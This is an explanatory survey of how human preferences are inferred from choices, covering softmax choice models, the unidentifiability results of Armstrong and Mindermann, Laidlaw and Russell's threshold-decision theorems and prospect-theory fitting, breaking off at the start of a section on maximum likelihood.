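# Inferring human preferences from choice data with models of bounded rationality

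## What is inferred, and from what data

Preference inference means estimating what people want from what they choose. Economists use it to forecast demand, and psychologists use it to measure attitudes to risk. AI researchers use it because the right objective for a machine is hard to write by hand for most complex tasks, as Milli (2022) points out in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*. For example, a designer of self-driving cars would have to state in advance how much arriving early is worth relative to each extra metre of distance from the next car. Having a system learn what people want and act on it is called value learning.

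Researchers infer a person's utilities from the choices the person makes. A utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome, and it can't be observed directly. The inference therefore relies on a human model, which is an assumed rule for how utilities lead to choices, including any errors the person makes. A human model of bounded rationality allows for people's limited knowledge, time and self-control.

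Most of the data come from three kinds of task. In a gamble experiment, a person chooses between, say, £50 for certain and a coin flip for £120, knowing the odds and prizes. In a repeated-choice experiment, the person picks among the same options many times and learns by trial what each one yields; utility received step by step like this is usually called "reward". In a pairwise comparison, the person picks the better of two things, such as two answers from a chatbot or two routes for a robot. Logs of clicks and recordings of people at work are also choice data, but with these the researcher must first work out which options the person had.

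### Why a prediction is not enough

A model that forecasts a person's next choice is useful to a shop, but an AI system that acts on the person's behalf needs more than a forecast. This is partly because it will face situations in which the person has never made a choice, with actions available to it that no human has. Ideally, it should also do better than the person would.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a thought experiment, which he calls the easy goal inference problem, in which we have unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. We would have no behaviour left to predict, but we would still have to find a reasonable account of what the human wants, and Christiano considers that problem wide open. A system that copied the table would reproduce the human's mistakes. Improving on the human requires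 a model of those mistakes, to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to throw out. He grants that simple error models work well enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

A model can predict choices well even when its inferred utilities are badly wrong. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning (the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour), Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate than the first model. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that richer data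 would reveal the real goal, since people study differently for an exam than for fun. This is plausible, but how much it helps depends on the data. As a counterexample, they cite language modelling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words long predicted it better than models built on the tree structure that linguists believe language has.

### Bayes' rule and the softmax choice rule

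The inference itself is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(utility | choices) ∝ P(choices | utility, human model) × P(utility)

The last term is the prior, what one believes about the person's utilities before seeing any choices. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of these choices if the person had a given set of utilities and chose as the human model describes. Multiplying the two for every candidate set of utilities, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior on the left. The likelihood depends on the human model, so the calculation requires one.

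A human model usually has two parts. One gives each option a value. For an option with uncertain outcomes the standard value is its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × u(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without carrying it has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an ideal chooser takes it.

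Real choosers do not always take the better option, and the second part of the model allows for that. The commonest version is the softmax choice rule:

P(choose i) = exp(β × value of i) / Σ exp(β × value of j), summing over all options j

Robotics papers call the softmax choice rule Boltzmann rationality; for two options it is the logit or Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β measures how consistently a person chooses. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come to pick the best option almost every time. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for the exponential form. It considers a person who settles for good enough, so that the chosen option falls short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the choice rules with that average shortfall, softmax has the maximum entropy, meaning it adds the fewest further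 assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives a small example. Someone picks sweet X over sweets A and B. Each sweet has utility 1 with prior probability 0.6 or utility 2 with prior probability 0.4, and β is 1. Applying Bayes' rule to the eight possible combinations of utilities raises the probability that X has utility 2 from 0.40 to 0.56. If every option had contained X, the choice would have given no evidence about X, and the probability would have stayed at 0.40.

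### Origin and scale

With two options the softmax rule reduces to a statement about log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B):

log-odds of A over B = β × (u(A) − u(B))

Suppose a person chooses A over B in 73 of 100 trials. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.0, so β × (u(A) − u(B)) is about 1.0. A utility gap of 1 with β = 1 fits the data as well as a gap of 10 with β = 0.1. The choices therefore can't distinguish a person who has a mild preference and follows it fairly reliably from one who cares ten times as much but chooses carelessly. More trials narrow the estimate of the product, whose 95% interval after 100 trials runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.4, but they can't separate β from the utility gap.

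A third option helps somewhat. If the same person picks B over C in 88 of 100 trials, the log-odds are about 2.0, and the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, whatever the value of β, provided it was the same in both sets of trials. If the person was more alert during the second set, a smaller gap between B and C would produce the same numbers.

Choices determine utilities only up to an origin and a scale. Adding 7 to every utility doesn't change the differences between them, and doubling every utility while halving β doesn't change the choice probabilities. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a SAS program that fits choice models, lists these problems as location shift and scale shift. Analysts deal with them by convention, for instance by setting one option's utility to zero and β to 1.

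This is harmless for a system that acts for one person, because expected utility theory gives the same advice under any choice of origin and any positive scale. But the theory needs more than a ranking of outcomes. If the utilities in the umbrella example change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4, so the advice reverses. The inference therefore has to get the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities right.

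The missing utility scale becomes an obstacle when a system serves several people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing makes a utility of 10 for Alice equal to a utility of 10 for Bob. Setting the rationality parameter β to 1 for both means treating the less consistent chooser as the one who cares less.

### What counts as a choice

The softmax rule applies to much more than laboratory choices. Jeon and colleagues use it in a single description, reward-rational choice, that covers most of the ways a person can give a robot information. The description specifies the set of options the person chose from, whether or not anybody listed them, and a grounding function that maps each option to robot behaviour that a reward function can score.

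In a pairwise comparison both ingredients are trivial, since the options are two behaviours and each stands for itself. When a person demonstrates a task, the options are all the ways the person could have done it. When a person decides whether to switch a robot off, the options are pressing the button and leaving it alone. Pressing it stands for what the robot did up to then followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The press is therefore a comparison between two behaviours, and Bayes' rule applies as before. If the observations are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, so one inference can combine demonstrations, comparisons and a press of the off switch.

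Researchers often have to guess the option set, meaning the options a person could have chosen. If they mistakenly include an option that was out of reach, they will conclude that the person did not want it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

People seem to reason about one another in much the same way. Jern and colleagues gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices made by other people and asked them to order the cards by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A softmax model inverted with Bayes' rule, with no parameters fitted to the students' answers, ordered the cards almost identically when the items were sweets (rank correlation 0.98) and nearly as well when they were electric shocks (0.90). In a further experiment, 30 participants treated a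 repeated choice as stronger evidence than a single one, although repetition would add no evidence if the chooser never erred. These results show that the softmax model captures much of people's common sense about what choices reveal, though their judgements can be wrong.

Softmax also has a well-known flaw, which Jern and colleagues illustrate with an old example from economics. A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Intuitively, the chance of driving should stay at a half, but softmax gives each of the three options a third, because under that rule a new option never changes the relative odds of the old ones. When softmax is used to infer preferences from choices, a decision to drive therefore counts as stronger evidence of a preference for driving when there are two colours of bus than when there is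 one.

### When the errors are systematic

Softmax treats mistakes as noise that averages out with enough data, and it assumes that bigger mistakes are rarer. Many human errors do not average out because they are systematic. For example, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same "mistake" each time, and a softmax model will attribute it to a taste for smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives this example and uses models of humans that include two kinds of systematic error.

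The model allows for false beliefs and for inconsistency over time. A person with a false belief acts sensibly on a wrong picture of the world. A person who is inconsistent over time divides the utility of an outcome d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the discounting. With k = 1, this person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. On day 30, the second preference reverses. A "Naive" person does not foresee the reversal, while a "Sophisticated" person does and plans around it.

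Evans and colleagues place Alice and Beth in a small grid of restaurants. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but goes into a doughnut shop just before she gets there. If she had set out for doughnuts, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same chain. Beth takes a longer route and reaches the café. A model whose only kind of error is softmax noise has to treat Alice's route as a mistake. A model that allows for Naive planning can explain it better: she prefers the café to the doughnut, but not by enough to resist the doughnut when it is close. The method infers utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise together, and often several explanations fit the data. If Beth's longer route also passes a closed noodle shop, she may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

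In one case, the same person chooses the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A preference for doughnuts is more likely under a model without time inconsistency, but allowing for time inconsistency gives a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café.

To check whether such conclusions are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the same episodes. In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations of the two walks, and they rated temptation highest (giving in to it for Alice, avoiding it for Beth). In the second, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without knowing whether the walker was well informed. Their three most common explanations matched the model's top three, with false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation. In the third, 50 people saw the three episodes with two doughnuts and one café, and 54%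 concluded that the person preferred the café, close to the model's 59%.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to 27 people against 23, which an even split of opinion could easily produce. It does count against the idea that everyone reads the most frequent choice as the favourite. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test. It makes an inference plausible, but the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues list a better standard among the priorities for further work.

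More data of the same kind can make a softmax model's inferences worse. Steinhardt and Evans simulated inference about a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. After six days of waiting, a model with only softmax noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, that model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns roughly to where it began. A model that allows for discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

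Inferring preferences sometimes requires collecting different data. Milli studied people who can restrict their own options before temptation strikes, for example by keeping no cigarettes in the house. What they wanted beforehand can't be recovered if they are treated as rational and the temptation is ignored. It can be recovered by asking them to compare menus of options, provided that they foresee their own weakness.

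### Two ways to get a human model

Every example so far used a parametric model of the human, which is a formula fixed in advance with a few numbers to estimate for each person, such as β and k. Prospect theory, which adds loss aversion and distorted probabilities to the valuation of gambles, is also parametric, as are the learning models that psychologists fit to repeated choices. These formulas contain a term for utility, so once the numbers are estimated, it is clear which part to give an AI system as the person's preferences. That term represents the person's actual preferences only if people make the errors in the formula and no others.

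The pooled strategy is to learn the human model from data. A flexible model, usually a neural network, trains on choices gathered from many people and many problems or experiments, and picks up regularities in their errors without a theorist having to specify them first. The AI researcher Rohin Shah tried a related idea within value learning. Because nobody knows exactly how people fall short of optimal choice, he set out to learn their shortcomings and their goals at the same time (Filan, 2020). This is hard because choices alone do not separate the two. A pooled model trained only to predict choices gives the probability of each one, and somebody still has to decide which part of that probability reflects what the person wants.

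## What choices alone cannot settle

Suppose a woman turns down a coin flip that would win her $150 or lose her $100, even though the flip pays $25 on average. At least three explanations fit her refusal.

Suppose a woman with $200 refuses a fair coin flip that would win her $150 or lose her $100. She may care less about each extra dollar the more she has. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, the flip, which would leave her with $350 or $100, has an expected utility of 5.23. Keeping her $200 has a utility of 5.30, so she is right to refuse. Or she may value every dollar equally but mistakenly count losses double when she chooses. The flip then looks to her like 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25, although by her own utilities it is worth +25. She may also want to be poor and always pick the option she likes less. If her utility is minus the logarithm of her wealth, the flip is the better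 option, so she refuses it.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a system maximising her utility would do |
|---|---|---|
| More money, with each extra dollar worth less | Picks the better option | Refuse the flip |
| More money, with every dollar worth the same | Counts losses double by mistake | Accept the flip |
| Less money | Picks the worse option | Accept the flip, and give her savings away |

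The explanation in the last row is absurd, but her refusal is not evidence against it, and a thousand more choices wouldn't be either. Someone who wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and reliably chooses against her own preferences, behaves exactly like an ordinary person.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, work out how far this problem extends. They describe a person's behaviour by a policy π, a function that gives the person's action in every possible situation. They then split the policy into a reward function R, which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and all of their errors. A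 pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, as in Christiano's thought experiment with the lookup table, so observing more of the person's behaviour would add no information.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves, in Theorem 1, that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Because this planner fits π with any reward function, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour excludes no reward function. The theorem also states that any planner that can produce π produces it from some reward function.

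Asking the woman what she wants does not remove the need for assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, which π already includes. To learn from the answer, the observer has to assume that she knows her own wishes and reports them fairly accurately. This assumption about the planner is usually sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values shift with details as small as the order of the questions.

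Lemma 6 of the paper lists three splits that fit any policy whatever:

- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function, and the reward is zero everywhere. The woman refuses the flip because refusing is what she does, and she wants nothing.
- The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in that situation and 0 for anything else. The woman refuses because she likes refusing.
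- The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The woman refuses because she hates refusing and always does what she hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Each contains a copy of π, so it predicts every choice perfectly, but none gives an AI system anything useful to pursue.

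### Older kinds of ambiguity

Researchers knew before this that behaviour underdetermines reward, even for a perfectly rational agent. Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning, gave the exact condition. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

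(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under π, so the inequality means that no single departure from π would increase that value. R = 0 always satisfies it, because every policy then earns zero.

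Amin and Singh distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers the zero reward and the arbitrary origin and scale of rewards: rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment observed but would lead to different behaviour in another. For example, a mouse in a maze with a single corridor shows little about what it likes. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design the environments freely can remove experimental unidentifiability, using a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The proof requires the agent to act optimally in every environment.

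Without that requirement, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe appears. It comes from not knowing how irrational the person is. Observing the person in more environments does not remove it, because the policy π already specifies their behaviour in all of them.

### The worst case

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the cost of pursuing the wrong reward by regret, which is the total reward that the best policy would earn minus the total that the chosen policy earns. Everitt and colleagues had proved a bound on regret in 2017 for a system that sees a corrupted version of its reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a system that infers reward from irrational behaviour. Whatever policy π the system follows,

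max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Some reward function gives the system at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment. If R is the reward function with the widest gap in value between its best and worst policies, the system's regret under R is its distance from the best policy. Under −R the ranking reverses, so its regret is its distance from the worst. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them must be half of it or more.

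In the coin-flip case, suppose the right decision earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1, so the largest possible regret is 2. A system that cannot tell which decision is right can choose between the two with equal probability. This guarantees an expected regret of 1, and no strategy guarantees a lower one.

This is a bound on what a system can guarantee while every reward function is still possible. It does not estimate the damage from a human model that is only slightly wrong. The bound is also not the new part of the paper. NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, published three reviews of it. One reviewer wrote that the bound was essentially the theorem of Everitt and colleagues and recommended emphasizing the argument about simplicity.

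### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule tends to favour the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived.

They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Starting from the simplest pair that fits the person, a program needs one short instruction to obtain π, by applying the planner to the reward, and a few more to turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

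For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. If (p, R) fits a person's choices, then so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. The minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so favoring simpler explanations can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Both arguments depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the symbol 0 could stand for the true pair, while every other pair needed an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which these conversions add at most c bits to a program, for some suitably small c. How to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. Switching from one language to another changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large.

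The size of c matters because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability under the standard simplicity prior. A gap of 10 bits therefore makes one pair about 1,000 times as probable as another. The reviewer who questioned the bound's novelty also objected that the submitted version put no upper limit on its constant, which could be large enough to make the results meaningless, but still expected the central claim to hold. The objection is weaker for the reversed pair, since it is hard to think of a practical language in which a double negation takes many bits.

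The degenerate pairs mislead a simplicity prior only if the true pair is noticeably more complex than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. They argue that a faithful planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, sometimes with their own earlier judgements, so a faithful pair must contain information that the behaviour does not. They also note that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple method.

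These arguments are weaker than the proofs. If wants and biases produce complex behaviour, the true pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. A long failure to find a method doesn't show that the method would be complicated. Another NIPS reviewer complained that the paper makes strong claims about human behaviour without any human data, which is a fair objection to the conjecture, though not to a theorem. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair is still nearly as simple as the true one.

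Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the indifferent pair is still among the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard pairs, but hybrids that behave like the indifferent pair in some situations and like the greedy pair in others could still meet that requirement.

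In a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why the problem is worse here than in physics. If tiny invisible angels pushed every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts, no experiment could reveal them, and an engineer who believed in them would build the same satellites. Two accounts of a person's preferences can likewise predict exactly the same behaviour, but an AI system that maximises one will do something very different from a system that maximises the other. A commenter on the post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. One account is that he drinks the coffee by mistake, and another is that he avoids the heroin by mistake, since he would be happy and want more once he had tried it.

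### What a formula assumes

Theorem 1 allows any planner, including one whose output does not depend on what the person wants. Nobody who fits a model to data allows that. The theorem does not apply to a parametric model, because such a model permits only a small family of planners, and we can identify the convention that removes each degenerate pair.

When the softmax rule is applied to gambles, its choice probabilities depend on the utilities, which excludes the indifferent planner. The analyst attaches utility to amounts of money and not to the act of refusing, which excludes a reward for whatever was done. To exclude the reversed pair, the analyst requires the consistency parameter β to be positive. The data can't show that it is, because β × u equals (−β) × (−u), so a person with utilities u and β = 2 makes exactly the same choices as a person with utilities −u and β = −2. The analyst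 therefore has to assume that β is positive, on the grounds that people tend to choose what they prefer.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as choosing well and can't be derived from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. Hardly anyone would dispute the normative assumption that β is positive. Others are more contentious, and the example of the woman with the coin flip shows the boundary between the two kinds.

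Once the analyst has restricted the planners, more choices can settle some questions. For example, to distinguish between two utility formulas, the analyst can offer her $110 for certain or a coin flip between $250 and nothing. If her utility is logarithmic and she has $200, she takes the $110. If every dollar is worth the same to her and she only exaggerates losses, she takes the flip, because it contains no losses. But if she takes the flip, she might exaggerate losses by mistake, or losing a dollar might really be twice as bad for her as gaining one is good. The doubling is part of the planner in the first account and part of the utility in the second, and both accounts predict the same choice in every possible gamble. Yet an AI system acting on her behalf should accept the original bet if the first account is right and refuse it if the second is. Fitting the model more precisely will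 not show which restriction on the planners is defensible.

This is the central point of Christiano's essay on the easy goal inference problem. Machine learning normally selects models by accuracy, which gives no guidance in choosing a model of the person's errors. Christiano also doubts that science will provide a standard for that choice. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI system to pursue on their behalf. Progress in cognitive science might settle the matter, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

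People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and hope that a small set of these would be enough for a machine to make similar judgments. Agreement makes such assumptions usable, but the assumptions can still be wrong.

Looking inside a person's head would not be enough to identify their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet against Bob. She may want his money and believe she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his hand is better. The algorithm in her head would distinguish the two cases, but only for someone who knew which variable represented her estimate of the cards and which represented her reading of Bob's confidence. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues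 that even complete knowledge of an algorithm does not determine which parts to label "beliefs" and which "preferences", so someone has to add assumptions about what the labels mean, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. He leaves open whether a few such assumptions would be enough or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are too entangled to separate.

### What uncertain decisions can reveal

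Choices can determine preferences exactly if the planner is suitably restricted. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove this in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* for yes-or-no decisions that have a correct answer, such as whether an emergency room doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can err by treating a healthy patient, with a loss of c, or by sending a sick one home, with a loss of 1 − c. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so the single number c captures the doctor's preferences.

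Let q be the probability, given the symptoms and test results, that the patient is having a heart attack. Let c be the loss from a needless treatment and 1 − c the loss from a missed heart attack. Treating has an expected loss of c × (1 − q), and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c) × q. Treating is at least as good when q ≥ c, so a doctor who decides optimally treats every patient whose q is above c. If she starts treating at a probability of 20%, then c = 0.2, and she regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as a needless treatment.

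To estimate c, the observer looks for the probability at which the decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell show that the estimate is within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c is roughly the density of cases close to the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough, because any doctor who prefers right answers to wrong ones treats all the sick patients and none of the healthy ones, whatever her c. Uncertainty in the decision, which one might expect to obscure the doctor's preferences, is what reveals them.

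Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to some doctors who do not decide optimally. If the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best use of them, and the observer knows this, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer doesn't know which information she ignores, the observer can still recover c under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. But if the observer assumes only that her decisions are close to optimal, and nothing about how they fall short, c cannot be identified even with unlimited data.

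The theorems also assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. This excludes a doctor who wants her patients to die but is bad at achieving this, just as assuming a positive β does. The observer must also know the true probabilities, and the doctor must weigh them as expected utility theory prescribes. Laidlaw and Russell leave departures from that theory, such as prospect theory, to future work, but they can change the inferred preferences considerably. Suppose the doctor has c = 0.2 but reacts to a 10% chance as if it were 20%. She will start treating at 10%, and an observer who assumes she is optimal will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment, when she actually considers it four times as bad.

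## Fitting utilities to choices between gambles

Many people react to a 10% chance as if it were larger, as the doctor did. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) gives a formula for this as part of cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles. In this model, people value changes from a reference point, whereas expected utility theory usually assumes they value their total wealth.

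### Values

The reference point is the outcome a person treats as neutral, so better outcomes count as gains and worse ones as losses. In a laboratory gamble, the reference point is usually what the person already has, but Tversky and Kahneman had no formal theory of where people place it, so the analyst has to assume where it is.

The assumption matters, as Tversky and Kahneman's experiment shows. The typical student was indifferent between a coin flip that would lose $20 or win $50 and one that would lose $50 or win $112, so it took an extra $62 of possible gain to make up for an extra $30 of possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to the first three amounts, which turned both losses into gains. With only gains possible, the typical student needed just $29 more in the better outcome to make up for $30 less in the worse one.

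Measuring each outcome x from the reference point, the value function is

v(x) = x^a for gains
v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for losses

When the curvature a is below 1, each additional dollar won or lost matters less. When λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, winning $100 has a value of about 58 and losing $100 has a value of about −129.

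A power function implies that multiplying the stakes multiplies a gamble's value by the same factor. This was roughly true of the students, who valued even chances of winning $50, $100 and $200 at 42%, 36% and 38% of the prize.

### Decision weights

For a gamble with a single prize, the model multiplies the value of the prize by a decision weight w(p), where p is the chance of winning it:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

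If γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains is γ = 0.61, which turns a 5% chance into a weight of 0.13, a 50% chance into 0.42 and a 95% chance into 0.79. The function therefore overweights small chances and underweights moderate and large ones. The weighting function for losses has the same form, with an exponent of 0.69.

When a gamble has several prizes, applying w to each probability separately gives absurd results. Consider a gamble with a one-in-six chance each of $5.98, $5.99 and $6. Each chance has a weight of 0.24, so the three add up to 0.72. A 50% chance of $6 has a weight of only 0.42, so the person would prefer the first gamble, although it has the same overall chance of winning and none of its prizes is larger than $6.

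Cumulative weights avoid this by ranking the outcomes. The weight of a gain is w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing better). The weight of a loss is w(chance of doing at least this badly) − w(chance of doing worse), using the exponent for losses. Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the rule with a roll of a die, in which a player wins the number shown in dollars if it is even and pays it if it is odd. The weight on winning $4, for example, is w(1/3) − w(1/6) = 0.336 − 0.239 = 0.097. Their estimates give the following values:

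| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$5 | 1/6 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |
| −$3 | 1/6 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −$1 | 1/6 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| $2 | 1/6 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| $4 | 1/6 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| $6 | 1/6 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |

The last column adds up to about −1.4, so the player refuses the game, even though it pays 50 cents on average. The best and worst outcomes each have at least about twice the weight of any other outcome, because the weighting function is steepest near zero.

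### Where the estimates come from

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each student a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The student then chose again with seven more closely spaced amounts, to narrow the range. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest amount the student rejected as the gamble's cash equivalent, the sure sum worth as much to the student as the gamble.

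They then fitted the formulas to each student's answers by nonlinear regression and reported the median of each parameter. These medians don't necessarily describe any one person. Someone with these median values would demand a possible win of about $274 to accept an even chance of losing $100, but the median student asked for $202. Tversky and Kahneman trusted the qualitative pattern more than the parameter values, because a fit tests the theory and the chosen formulas at the same time.

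### What expected utility gets wrong

Suppose a person behaves exactly as the formulas predict with a = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, and an analyst asks what a 5% chance of $100 is worth to them. The gamble has a value of 0.13 × 100^0.88, or about 7.6. A sure $10 has nearly the same value, so the person answers $10.

The analyst assumes expected utility with a power curve, u(x) = x^r, and looks for the exponent that explains this answer:

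0.05 × 100^r = 10^r, so r = log(0.05) / log(0.10) = 1.30

An exponent above 1 means that each extra dollar is worth more than the one before, so the analyst concludes that the person loves risk. There are now three ways to value a 50% chance of $100:

- The analyst's curve gives 100 × 0.5^(1/1.30), or about $59.
- The person's own utility curve with the true probability gives 100 × 0.5^(1/0.88), or about $45.
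- The person's own choices, which use the weight 0.42, give 100 × 0.42^(1/0.88), or about $37.

The $45 is below the average payoff of $50 because the person's utility curve flattens slightly. The $37 is lower still because the person also underweights an even chance. The $59 is too high because the analyst's model has no term for probability distortion, so the fit bends the utility curve to account for the person's overweighting of a 5% chance. The bent curve raises the estimated value of the 50% gamble, although at that probability the distortion lowers the gamble's value to the person. An assistant using this curve would choose the gamble over a sure $50, which the person would not do with or without the distortion. The assistant should use $45 if the distortion is a mistake and $37 if it isn't, but the analyst can't tell which from the fit.

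The students' actual answers show the same problem. For each chance of winning $100, the table compares the median cash equivalent with the value implied by the median parameters. The last column gives the exponent that an expected-utility analyst would infer from that cash equivalent alone.

| Chance of $100 | Students' median | Prospect theory | Exponent under expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
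| 5% | $14 | $10 | 1.52 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | 1.00 |
| 50% | $36 | $37 | 0.68 |
| 75% | $52 | $53 | 0.44 |
| 95% | $78 | $77 | 0.21 |

The same students look risk-seeking in the top row and extremely cautious in the bottom row. Prospect theory's predictions come within about a dollar of every answer except the first, and Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonable fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. With losses the pattern reverses. The median student would pay $8 to escape a 5% chance of losing $100, which is more than the average loss of $5, but only $42 to escape a 50% chance of losing $100, which is less than the average loss of $50. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern, seeking risk for unlikely gains and likely losses and avoiding it for likely gains and unlikely losses.

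### Maximum likelihood

Most data sets record single choices and not cash equivalents, and people don't always choose the same way twice. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six gambles in different sessions, the students' cash equivalents in one session had an average correlation of only 0.55 with those in the next. The softmax rule allows for this inconsistency, with the sum of a gamble's weighted values taking the place of its expected utility. The log-likelihood of a set of choices is the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities:

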